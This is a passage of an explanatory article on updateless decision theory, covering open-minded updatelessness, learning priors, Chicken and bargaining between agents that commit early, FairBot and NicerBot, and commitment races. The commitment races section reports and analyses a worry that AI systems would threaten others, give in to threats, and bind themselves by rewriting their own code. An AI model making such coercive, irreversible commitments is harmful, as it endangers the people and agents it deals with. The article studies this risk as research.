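In the most general case, the next observation can depend on every detail of the agent's policy, so the agent needs a separate set of probabilities for each policy. Locally affine environments are simpler. In these, changing how often the agent takes an action in one situation has the same effect on the next observation in another situation, whatever the agent does elsewhere. The agent then needs only the effect of its actions in each situation on the next observation in each other situation, which takes about *k* · *m*²ⁿ numbers.

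With infra-Bayesian updating, the agent may need even less detail than this, because the quantity *b* summarizes everything that happens in other branches as a single expected utility. If each earlier self estimates only how actions in later situations affect its own expected utility, it needs about *k* · *m*ⁿ numbers.

| What the agent estimates | Two actions, two observations, ten steps |
|---|---|
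| The result of every policy in every situation | About 3.7 × 10³¹¹ |
| The effect of every situation on every other | 2,097,152 |
| The effect of every situation on present expected utility | 2,048 |

An agent can often make the last kind of estimate without knowing the details. For example, it might learn from experience that keeping secrets generally helps, without knowing which situations benefit. But the number of estimates still doubles with each extra step, from 2,048 for ten steps to about 2.1 million for twenty. Diffractor suggests grouping similar situations to reduce the number further but doesn't know a principled way to do so.

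According to the index of the series, the eighth of ten posts would give an algorithm, but in December 2025 the index still listed only the first five. Without the full algorithm and a complete account of its assumptions, it is hard to judge whether UDT1.01 would be optimal for any realistic agent.

### Possibilities the agent had never considered

A later self may also think of something its earlier self had not imagined. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. An agent can plan for a hypothesis it considers improbable, but not for one it is unaware of. They worry that an early AI might rush into a commitment and only later think of a reason against it.

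A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with, had it known of the possibility. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

The example is a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. Alice sees whether the predictor swerves or dares, then chooses. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she would dare even if it dared, and otherwise it dares. Alice plans to dare whatever the predictor does. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her that the predictor might be "crazy", meaning that it always dares.

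Let *p* be the probability she now thinks she should have assigned at the outset to the predictor being crazy. With the same payoffs as before, her options are as follows.

| Alice's response to a predictor that dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should therefore swerve if *p* is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have given the two types equal probability, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1.

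Revising a prior in this way differs from updating. An updating agent that has seen the predictor dare knows that daring now means a crash, so it swerves whatever *p* is. An open-minded Alice with *p* = 0.05 still dares, because her policy would have been worth −0.5 at the outset. She allows for a possibility she had missed, but does not treat the predictor's move as settled when she compares policies.

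A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded agent. If it foresees that seeing it dare will make her think of crazy predictors and then swerve, it dares. She then gets −1, whereas the predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues consider a variant of the agent that revises its plan only when doing so can't be exploited in this way. This variant keeps daring, so it loses 10 whenever the predictor really is crazy.

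Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that sometimes gets exploited. Under Alice's revised prior, its policy is the best one available, and avoiding crashes is worth an occasional loss to a normal predictor. This argument is convincing if she trusts the revised prior. But an opponent that can choose which new possibilities come to her attention may be able to influence that prior.

One proposed rule for setting the new prior, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the old hypotheses' relative probabilities the same. If two of them had probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and a new one receives 1/4, they become 1/2 and 1/4. Critics object that a new possibility may itself be evidence for one old hypothesis over another. The rule also doesn't help Alice. She had considered only one type of predictor, so any value of *p* satisfies the rule, but her choice depends only on whether *p* is above 1/10.

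In the comments under *Open-minded updatelessness*, a co-author explained that once Alice has thought of the crazy predictor, she must still choose whether to judge her commitments by her old prior or by the one she should have had. A reader objected that future updates shouldn't matter, because an agent must expect its future beliefs to match its present ones on average. The co-author replied that open-minded agents need not violate this principle, at least in the version defined for agents whose awareness can grow.

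An open-minded agent might still choose to become closed-minded, giving up its willingness to revise its policy. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons: thinking about new possibilities takes computing power, the agent may fear adopting beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, and others may find a closed-minded agent's commitments easier to predict.

### Learning which prior to use

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that an agent may need to revise its prior even if it has thought of every possibility. In his example, Omega repeats the same mugging every week, always using the same coin toss. The coin landed tails, so the agent pays $100 each week. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid after tails.

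Each payment looks as good as the first when judged by the original prior, so a standard updateless agent keeps paying forever. By the hundredth week it has lost $10,000 for the sake of a branch that never happened. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay once will start to have doubts, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi.

An updateless agent can fail to learn. Suppose its prior gives a 50% probability to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policies match those of an agent that updates. If the reward is $20,000, refusing to pay Omega on Earth is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000 under this prior, while paying is worth only 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. The agent therefore refuses to pay, even after a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth.

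No-mega poses a similar problem, but Demski's point is about where the prior comes from. We usually say that an updateless agent solves counterfactual mugging, but that is because we give it a prior that contains only that game. A real agent would have to learn what game it was in, so it would need a broad prior, which would likely contain something like Lizard World. Soto makes a related complaint in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, where he expects "trapped priors" to make updateless agents do worse on average in complex environments.

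Demski considers a requirement he calls Eventual Learning. Let *P*ₜ be the beliefs the agent would have if it updated on everything it had observed by time *t*. At time *t*, the agent chooses its policy using an older set of beliefs, *P*ₖ, where *k* lags behind *t* but grows without limit. For example, let *k* be *t*/100, rounded down, with time measured in weeks:

- If Omega keeps using the coin from week 1, the agent pays for 99 weeks. In week 100, *k* reaches 1, the agent treats the coin as settled, and it stops paying.
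- If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent has never yet updated on the latest toss. Once it has learned how the game works, it keeps paying.

Demski offers this as an illustration and does not claim that rationality requires it. Stopping in week 100 is a mistake according to the original prior, so the early self would want to prevent it. This is the usual argument that an updating agent will rewrite itself to be updateless.

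*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replies that nobody has shown that an updateless agent would choose not to modify itself, either. Demski knew of no tiling theorem for UDT when he wrote it, though he and his colleagues sketched results for several versions the following year. He also expected an agent with a very broad prior to modify itself, since it could recognize the problem with Lizard World as well as we can.

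Another way to let an updateless agent learn is to limit how much one branch can depend on what the agent does in others. Diffractor finds such a limit in "strong" locally affine environments, where the formula for the next observation gives a genuine probability, between 0 and 1, under every policy. Locally affine environments in general may not have it. Suppose there are two actions and two possible observations, and let *s*ₕ be the probability of taking action 1 in situation *h*. The probability of a particular observation is then

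*c* + Σₕ *w*ₕ · *s*ₕ

where *w*ₕ is the influence of situation *h*. A policy that takes action 1 wherever *w*ₕ is positive makes this probability as high as possible, and one that takes action 1 wherever *w*ₕ is negative makes it as low as possible. The difference between them is Σₕ |*w*ₕ|. Both results must lie between 0 and 1, so the total influence can't exceed 1.

Roughly, the agent makes a choice for its effect on that observation rather than for its local results only when |*w*ₕ| is greater than the probability of reaching *h*. On average, the agent therefore makes at most one such choice, because the probabilities of reaching those situations add up to less than the total influence. Lizards who cared equally about every decision on Earth could not have much effect on most of them. But this average is over the agent's prior, so an agent in a history to which its prior assigned a very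 low probability might still keep deferring to its early self.

The limit is an assumption about the world, and Omega's repeated mugging violates it. Demski compares this assumption to the one that an environment contains no deadly traps, which researchers often make when they study how agents learn by exploring. Such an assumption can help researchers prove theorems even though the world contains traps.

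He also considers letting the hypotheses in the prior bargain instead of giving them fixed weights. A bargain might allow one branch to lose $100 for another's sake, but not $100 every week forever. It might also give less weight to lizards who demand too much. But in a single mugging, the tails branch gets nothing in return for paying, so it has no reason to agree unless the mugging is part of a larger bargain.

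Demski argues that an agent can trust beliefs it cannot write down. He is answering an imagined objection that an agent must trust its own prior because that prior is the best description of the world it can give. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, or that her own will be more accurate next year, without knowing what those beliefs are. In principle, her prior could include every set of beliefs she might later adopt and a response to each. But those beliefs may be at least as large and complicated as her present ones, and so would not fit inside them.

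He then asks what prior we should give an AI that makes updateless decisions on our behalf. A very broad prior would lead it to sacrifice things we value for worlds we don't believe in, so it should presumably use ours. But we can't write ours down exactly. Suppose we had narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI could work out which was right. If the AI stayed updateless about that question, it would keep compromising between the two, even if the result was a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. We would want it to learn which prior is right and then use it to make updateless decisions. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

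This lets the later self correct the prior if it finds that the early self chose badly, but not simply replace the prior with its present beliefs. In a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a co-author of the original proposal explained that the proposal had always allowed two kinds of revision, one prompted by new possibilities and the other by reflection on how to set priors.

The later self must then distinguish a correction to the prior from an ordinary update. Demski says this requires a standard for priors other than accuracy. In counterfactual mugging, we say the correct prior gives heads and tails equal probability, although the coin landed tails. The most accurate prior would have given tails a probability of 1, and an agent that adopted it would refuse to pay.

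## Choosing in advance against agents who do the same

In most of the problems so far, one agent chooses a policy and a predictor responds to it, without trying to fix a policy of its own first. When two updateless agents meet, each wants the other to respond to its policy, and they can't both get what they want.

### A game of Chicken

We return to the game of Chicken from the last section, in which each driver can swerve or dare (drive straight on). We also need a payoff for when both drivers swerve, which we set at −0.5. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

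| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who commits first gains against one who responds. If Alice commits to daring, Bob does best to swerve, and Alice gets 0 instead of −1. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes this as an updateless agent's advantage over agents that update. The updateless agent can bully them and can also commit to ignoring bullies.

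Suppose Bob may have fixed his policy early too. Let *d* be Alice's early probability that he has committed to daring. Otherwise, he will respond to her policy as before. Committing to dare is worth −10*d* to her and committing to swerve is worth −1, so she dares if *d* is below 1/10. At *d* = 5%, she dares and expects to lose 0.5. But if Bob has the same beliefs about her, he also dares, and they each lose 10, even though each chose the best policy by their own early beliefs.

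Two copies of the same program would avoid the crash, because each would know that the other will make the same choice, but Alice and Bob can't be sure that their choices will match.

The conflict remains even when drivers are willing to wait. Suppose each driver either commits early to daring or waits to respond, and that both swerve if both wait. If both commit early, each gets −10. If only one does, that driver gets 0 and the other gets −1. If both wait, each gets −0.5. These are the payoffs in the table above, so choosing when to decide is itself a game of Chicken.

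### More to decide and less time to think

An updateless agent wants the option of moving first, since it can still choose to wait. It wants to set the terms that others respond to and to know how they will respond. When two such agents meet, each tries to settle its policy before the other does, and neither wants to look at the other's choice first. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

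The decision also gets more complicated. In Chicken, an agent has two actions. If it wants to choose a response to each of the other driver's actions, it has 2² = 4 tables to compare. If it wants to respond to whichever of those tables the other driver uses, it has 2⁴ = 16, and at the next level it has 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Yet it has to choose earlier at each level, so that the other agent has time to take its choice into account. With the logarithmic rule from early policy selection, applied once for each level, the agent soon runs out of time:

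| What the agent chooses | Options | Steps it has to think |
|---|---|---|
| An action | 2 | 10¹² |
| A response to each action | 4 | 12 |
| A response to each table of responses | 16 | About 1 |

Demski concludes that two agents choosing policies early have the same coordination problem as two agents choosing actions late, but with more options and less time.

Thinking for longer also has a disadvantage. One commenter under Demski's post defended an agent that swerves if it can prove that its opponent won't. An opponent might exploit such an agent by turning himself into a madman who never swerves. The commenter argued that the agent should crash into the madman, because an opponent who foresaw the crash would have had no reason to become one.

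Another commenter asked what a person should do against a version of this agent with vastly more computing power. The commenter would refuse to swerve, expecting the agent to simulate this refusal and swerve itself. To crash instead, the agent would have to disregard the result of its own simulation, which is again the problem of logical updatelessness. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent's extra computing power makes it easier to exploit.

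### Learning which equilibrium one is in

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. Chicken has three. In one, only Alice dares, and in another, only Bob does. In the third, each dares with probability 1/19, which makes daring and swerving equally good. A player who knows which equilibrium they are in knows what to do, but Alice can't work out which one it is from the payoffs, because her position is the same as Bob's.

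In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game many times, in reality or in their heads. In fictitious play, for example, each player records what the other has done in imagined rounds and chooses the best response to that record. Demski argues that selecting an equilibrium therefore requires learning. An updating agent also has trouble guessing what others will do, but it can draw on past experience. Demski says an updateless agent that fixes its policy before consulting this experience is "going in blind".

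Learning through repetition also changes the game. A driver who keeps daring may teach the other to swerve, even if daring goes badly at first. According to the folk theorem in game theory, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of a repeated game if the players care enough about later rounds and each does better than the worst the others could force on them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players might always cooperate or might defect nearly all the time. Demski sees some progress in this, since the usual equilibria of the one-shot game involve only defection. The players now need a way to avoid the bad equilibria.

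A shared signal can help, such as a traffic light that randomly assigns one driver to dare and the other to swerve. If both obey, they never crash and each gets an average of −0.5. Neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys, so game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. But the drivers must watch the same light and agree on what its colors mean. An updateless agent could adopt a policy of obeying a light, but it would have to choose the light without first finding out which one the other agent obeys.

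Slepnev was more pessimistic, writing in the comments that no player is best at games with several players, because the best choice depends on who else is playing. Another commenter supported this by arguing that if players aim for different equilibria, the best choice for one depends on which equilibrium the other is aiming for. Demski accepted that no strategy is best against everyone, but he wanted a theory in which an agent reasons about other agents as it reasons about the rest of the world. Such an agent would at least have a best strategy given its own uncertainty, as a single player does.

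### Veils of ignorance

Under some moral theories, people should choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they will occupy. An updateless agent similarly chooses a single policy for both heads and tails before it knows which branch it will be in.

Suppose a rule takes 60 from whoever turns out better off and gives the worse-off person something worth 100. If *q* is the probability of being better off, the rule is worth

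100(1 − *q*) − 60*q* = 100 − 160*q*

The rule is worth 20 at *q* = 0.5 and −12 at *q* = 0.7. If a single agent chooses the rule for itself in both positions, it uses one value of *q*, so its two versions agree on whether to follow the rule. But if Alice's prior gives 0.5 and Bob's gives 0.7, she accepts the rule and he rejects it, even though both are choosing in advance.

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that a common prior is a reasonable assumption within one agent but not between two. People often have similar beliefs because they have learned from the same world for a long time. Agents who step behind a veil of ignorance lose what they have learned, including what they know about each other's veils. He suggests that agents might do better if they first learned from experience and then used it to choose carefully what to be ignorant of, since their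 veils would be more likely to match.

### FairBot as a player in a repeated game

An agent can sometimes make its choice depend on the other agent's without either having to go first. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before playing one round of the game. It uses provability logic to build programs that cooperate with each other even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The simplest example is FairBot from earlier, which cooperates with its copies because it can prove that they will cooperate.

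If two ordinary players both cooperate, each can gain by switching to defection. But as *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out, two FairBots form a program equilibrium, in which neither player gains by submitting a different program. A program that defects against FairBot can't get it to cooperate, so it gets 1 instead of 2.

FairBot appears to cooperate without any learning. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* contrasts the contest between such programs with Robert Axelrod's earlier tournament, in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Demski argues that the two are more alike than they look. Researchers can calculate what these programs do by working through a series of imaginary rounds, treating "Peano arithmetic proves *P*" as true in a round if *P* has been true in every earlier round. FairBot then becomes Grim Trigger, a strategy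 that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects.

In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and FairBot's move comes first.

| FairBot's opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Always defects | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Cooperates if it can prove that FairBot defects | C, C | C, D | D, D | D, D |

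No moves come before round 1, so every statement counts as provable there and FairBot cooperates. The rounds are imaginary. The programs play only once, and each makes the move it settles on over the rounds. FairBot therefore defects against a program that always defects, even though it cooperates in round 1.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* reads the proof similarly, replacing "provably cooperates" with "cooperated before". If "before" means only the previous day, FairBot copies its opponent's last move, as in the strategy tit-for-tat. If it means every earlier day, FairBot defects forever after its opponent's first defection.

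Demski offers the analogy as an intuition and says it is far from a proof. The analogy suggests that even a purely logical program coordinates by responding to something like experience. It also makes FairBot look less impressive as a model of cooperation, since Grim Trigger is only one of many strategies the folk theorem allows.

### NicerBot

FairBot looks for a proof that the other player will cooperate. An agent built on a logical inductor can instead estimate the probability of this. It could then cooperate with the same probability, but two agents that copy each other might settle on any probability, including zero. NicerBot avoids this by adding a small margin *δ* to its estimate. If *δ* is 0.05 and one NicerBot cooperates 30% of the time, the other responds with 35%, the first with 40%, and so on until both always cooperate.

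As we saw earlier, this gives the other player a reason to cooperate more, but the incentive stops just short of full cooperation because NicerBot's probability of cooperating can't go above 1. Once the other player's probability of cooperating, *c*, exceeds 1 − *δ*, NicerBot always cooperates and the other player gets 3 − *c*, which falls as *c* rises. The other player's best choice is therefore *c* = 1 − *δ*, which gives them 2 + *δ*. At *δ* = 0.05, a player who cooperates 95% of the time gets 2.05, while NicerBot gets 1.90. NicerBot is not a best response to itself, so two NicerBots are not in equilibrium. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* nevertheless suggests that agents using early policy selection might end up moving around near this strategy.

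In *Predictable Exploration*, the shrewd player defects to get better terms, holding out for "NicerBot++", which adds a much larger margin. At *δ* = 0.3, the shrewd player gets 2.30 and the generous one gets 1.40. The generous player still gets more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection as long as *δ* is below 0.5. So agents that can both commit to cooperating may still compete over the terms.

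Demski says he doesn't know what happens in general when two agents select policies early. Their choices can depend on any statement that their markets price, including statements unrelated to the game, so he expects the results to look more like correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria. He also expects the results to change a lot if the agents use different rules for *f*. For example, if one agent chooses after 12 steps and the other after 10,000, the second could be left to respond to the first one's choice.

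*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* (2017) presents ProbabilisticFairBot, a strategy intended to keep more of FairBot's advantages. Each player receives one random sample from an accurate forecast of the other's action. If the other player cooperates with probability 0.7, for example, the sample is "cooperate" 70% of the time. ProbabilisticFairBot takes the sampled action, or cooperates if the sample is blank. It never cooperates more often than its opponent, so nobody can exploit it. Blank samples have probability zero, but the rule for handling them determines which of the consistent forecasts the players receive. With this rule, two ProbabilisticFairBots always cooperate.

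The weak point is the source of the forecast. A commenter observed that real agents would have to produce it themselves and confirm that the other player was following the same scheme. If they could prove this about each other by a Löbian argument, they could use the same kind of argument to cooperate directly. The post describes its own treatment as very informal. In 2019, Demski judged that models of this sort covered only special cases or relied on unrealistic assumptions.

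### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) extends the worry about Chicken to threats and bargaining. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat. It therefore gains by committing before others do, but two such agents can each commit without knowing what the other has done, like two drivers who both throw their steering wheels out of the window.

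The outcome depends on the order in which agents learn about each other's commitments, which may differ from the order in which they make them. An agent that commits on Monday can lose to one that commits on Friday if the first works out on Sunday, before committing, what the second will do. Going updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo expects agents to be strongly tempted to do so early.

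His main example involves two AI systems that both commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One treats it as unfair to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

These rules often give the same result, but not always. Suppose Alice and Bob can split $100 if they reach a deal, and Bob has no use for more than $50.

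| Rule | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $66.67 | $33.33 |

If Alice has committed to the second rule and Bob to the first, their demands add up to $116.67, so there is no deal. Each sees the other as a bully who must be punished, though neither set out to make an unreasonable demand.

One objection is that a capable agent would foresee this and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agent faces pressure to commit before it has become that wise. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and both gain if they keep going, but each would like to stop first. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little sooner.

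Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, but a program can do so by changing its own code, and that concern for reputation may restrain an AI less than it restrains a person. He also considers the possibility that any AI foolish enough to rush into commitments might be unable to do much harm, but he doesn't want to rely on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and later being glad that he had no way to bind himself.

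### What an agent gives up by not responding

Soto develops the same worry in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about an opponent can respond well to that opponent, but the opponent may foresee this and use it to control the agent. Refusing to learn about the opponent doesn't fully protect the agent, because even thinking about the opponent's incentives reveals something about what the opponent will do. An agent worried about being controlled may therefore commit after very little thought.

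We can quantify this trade-off in Chicken. Alice can either dare whatever she learns or plan to swerve if she learns that Bob has committed to daring. As before, *d* is her probability that he has already committed. Let *e* be the probability that, if he hasn't, he foresees her plan to swerve and commits in order to exploit it.

| Alice's policy | Bob had already committed | Bob could exploit her | Bob couldn't exploit her | Expected value |
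|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever she learns | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10*d* |
| Swerve if Bob has committed | −1 | −1 | 0 | −*d* − (1 − *d*)*e* |

At *d* = 5%, being willing to swerve is better if *e* is below about 47%. As with the choice of *f*, the answer depends on what she believes before she has the information.

Her beliefs can also stop her from correcting a mistake. Suppose Alice's prior gives *e* = 60%. Daring regardless then looks better, at −0.5 against −0.62, so she adopts that policy for every game she will play. In fact, half of the drivers she meets have already committed, and none of the others would exploit her. She loses an average of 5 per game when she could lose 0.5. She can notice this, but her policy doesn't let her act on it. This is the sort of "trapped prior" Soto warned about. Open-minded updatelessness would let her revise the prior, but drivers who foresaw the revision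 could try to exploit that too.

Soto suggests that agents that take such risks may not survive. Someone who stakes everything on each favorable bet maximizes their expected wealth but will almost certainly go broke, while someone who stakes only a fraction lasts longer. An agent that commits to daring stakes a great deal on its prior. But Soto also says that agents who always respond may lose most of what they have to bullies. We can't tell which effect is stronger without knowing how common committed and responsive agents are.

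### Best by one's own prior

In the comment mentioned earlier, Yudkowsky said an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. He thought information could hurt such an agent only if someone accepted a loss to punish it for learning. Soto agreed that choosing in advance is exactly right for an agent that wants to do as well as possible as judged by its own prior.

Their agreement on this does not solve the problem of the crash in Chicken, where Alice and Bob each chose the best policy according to their own priors and lost 10. Yudkowsky's point supports updateless choice as a standard for one agent, but it gives no reason to expect good results when two agents with different priors follow it.

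A commenter also questioned whether updateless agents can race to decide first. The commenter argued that each agent is a fixed program, so calculating its decision only reveals what it was always going to do, and neither agent decides first. Soto replied that the agents don't know their own outputs while they are still reasoning. If Alice thinks that her daring makes Bob more likely to swerve, she has a reason to settle on daring, even though her eventual output was a mathematical fact all along.

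Unpredictability offers some protection, because Bob can exploit Alice's willingness to swerve only if he can foresee it. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can base its choice on random numbers that no opponent can predict. But an agent that nobody can predict gives up the benefits of being trusted, which were a large part of the case for choosing in advance.

### Whether capable agents would find fair terms

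Soto takes Yudkowsky to believe that sufficiently intelligent agents would avoid commitment races and reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Soto argues that greater intelligence makes tasks of fixed difficulty easier, such as beating a human at Go, but doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of oneself. Bargaining may be more like playing a copy, because as agents become more capable, they find better ways to coordinate but also cleverer ways to get a larger share. Soto grants that coordination might improve faster, but wants an argument for it.

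Agents don't have to agree exactly on what is fair if they respond to unfairness in proportion. A commenter under Soto's post suggested that an agent facing a driver who has committed to daring should also dare, just often enough to make the driver regret the commitment. If Alice dares with probability *r*, the driver gets −10*r*. When *r* is above 5%, this is worse than the −0.5 the driver would get from sharing the outcome fairly. Alice's payoff is −1 − 9*r*, or −1.45 at *r* = 5%, which is 0.45 worse than always giving way but far better than always daring.

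The same idea limits the damage from an honest disagreement about how to split the $100. Suppose Alice proposes to keep $66.67, and Bob thinks she deserves $50. If he accepts with probability just under 75%, she expects slightly less than $50, so she gains nothing by demanding more than he thinks is fair. They still reach a deal almost three quarters of the time, whereas they would get nothing if each committed rigidly to their own split.

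Soto doubted that this settles the matter. Once Alice has learned that the other driver won't swerve, she needs a reason to risk a crash, such as caring about fairness for its own sake or about how other possible drivers would have behaved. The other driver could also adopt a higher-level policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his. The method works well against opponents who respond to incentives, but if they have already committed and can't change course, Alice loses the extra 0.45 without getting anything in return.

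*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, can easily resist being influenced in this way if it commits before it simulates the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and wrote that commitment races might remain a serious problem. The author still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

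### Conditional commitments

A policy can make one agent's cooperation depend on the other's, as FairBot does. A commenter on Soto's post described a general version in which the agent works out a joint policy that would be good for everyone, then does its part if it is confident enough that the others will do theirs. In Chicken, the joint policy could be to obey a shared signal that tells one driver to swerve.

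Soto replied that an agent has to think about the others before it can become confident in them, and an agent in a commitment race is afraid to do that. If all the agents start out fairly sure that such thinking is safe, or that the gains justify the risk, they will do it and may well reach an agreement. If their early beliefs are less favorable, they will commit first. Soto considered this one of the more promising routes to cooperation, but it still depends on the agents' priors.

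If every agent updated on calculations but not on observations, as a commenter proposed earlier, commitment races would be much less of a problem. Soto objected that one agent could then gain by committing early, because the others would think first, respond to what they found, and give way, as Bob did for Alice.

Agents could also agree on a waiting period in which no commitment is binding. At the end, each would confirm or withdraw its commitment, and could make that choice depend on what the others do. Two drivers who had both announced that they would dare could then notice the conflict and back down. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so they could race again to confirm first. The waiting period also works only if both drivers accept it before either makes a binding commitment.

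Agents could go further by signing a contract in the form of a program. Each signer lets the program influence its actions, and the program chooses a single policy for all the signers, as one updateless agent would for its different branches. Alice and Bob would no longer need to predict each other, and the program's choice could depend on who had signed. They would still have to choose the same contract, and if several were available, Alice would prefer one that usually let her dare. An agent that signs also starts responding to a calculation that its original policy may not have allowed for. If it had already fixed its policy permanently, it could sign only if that policy included signing.
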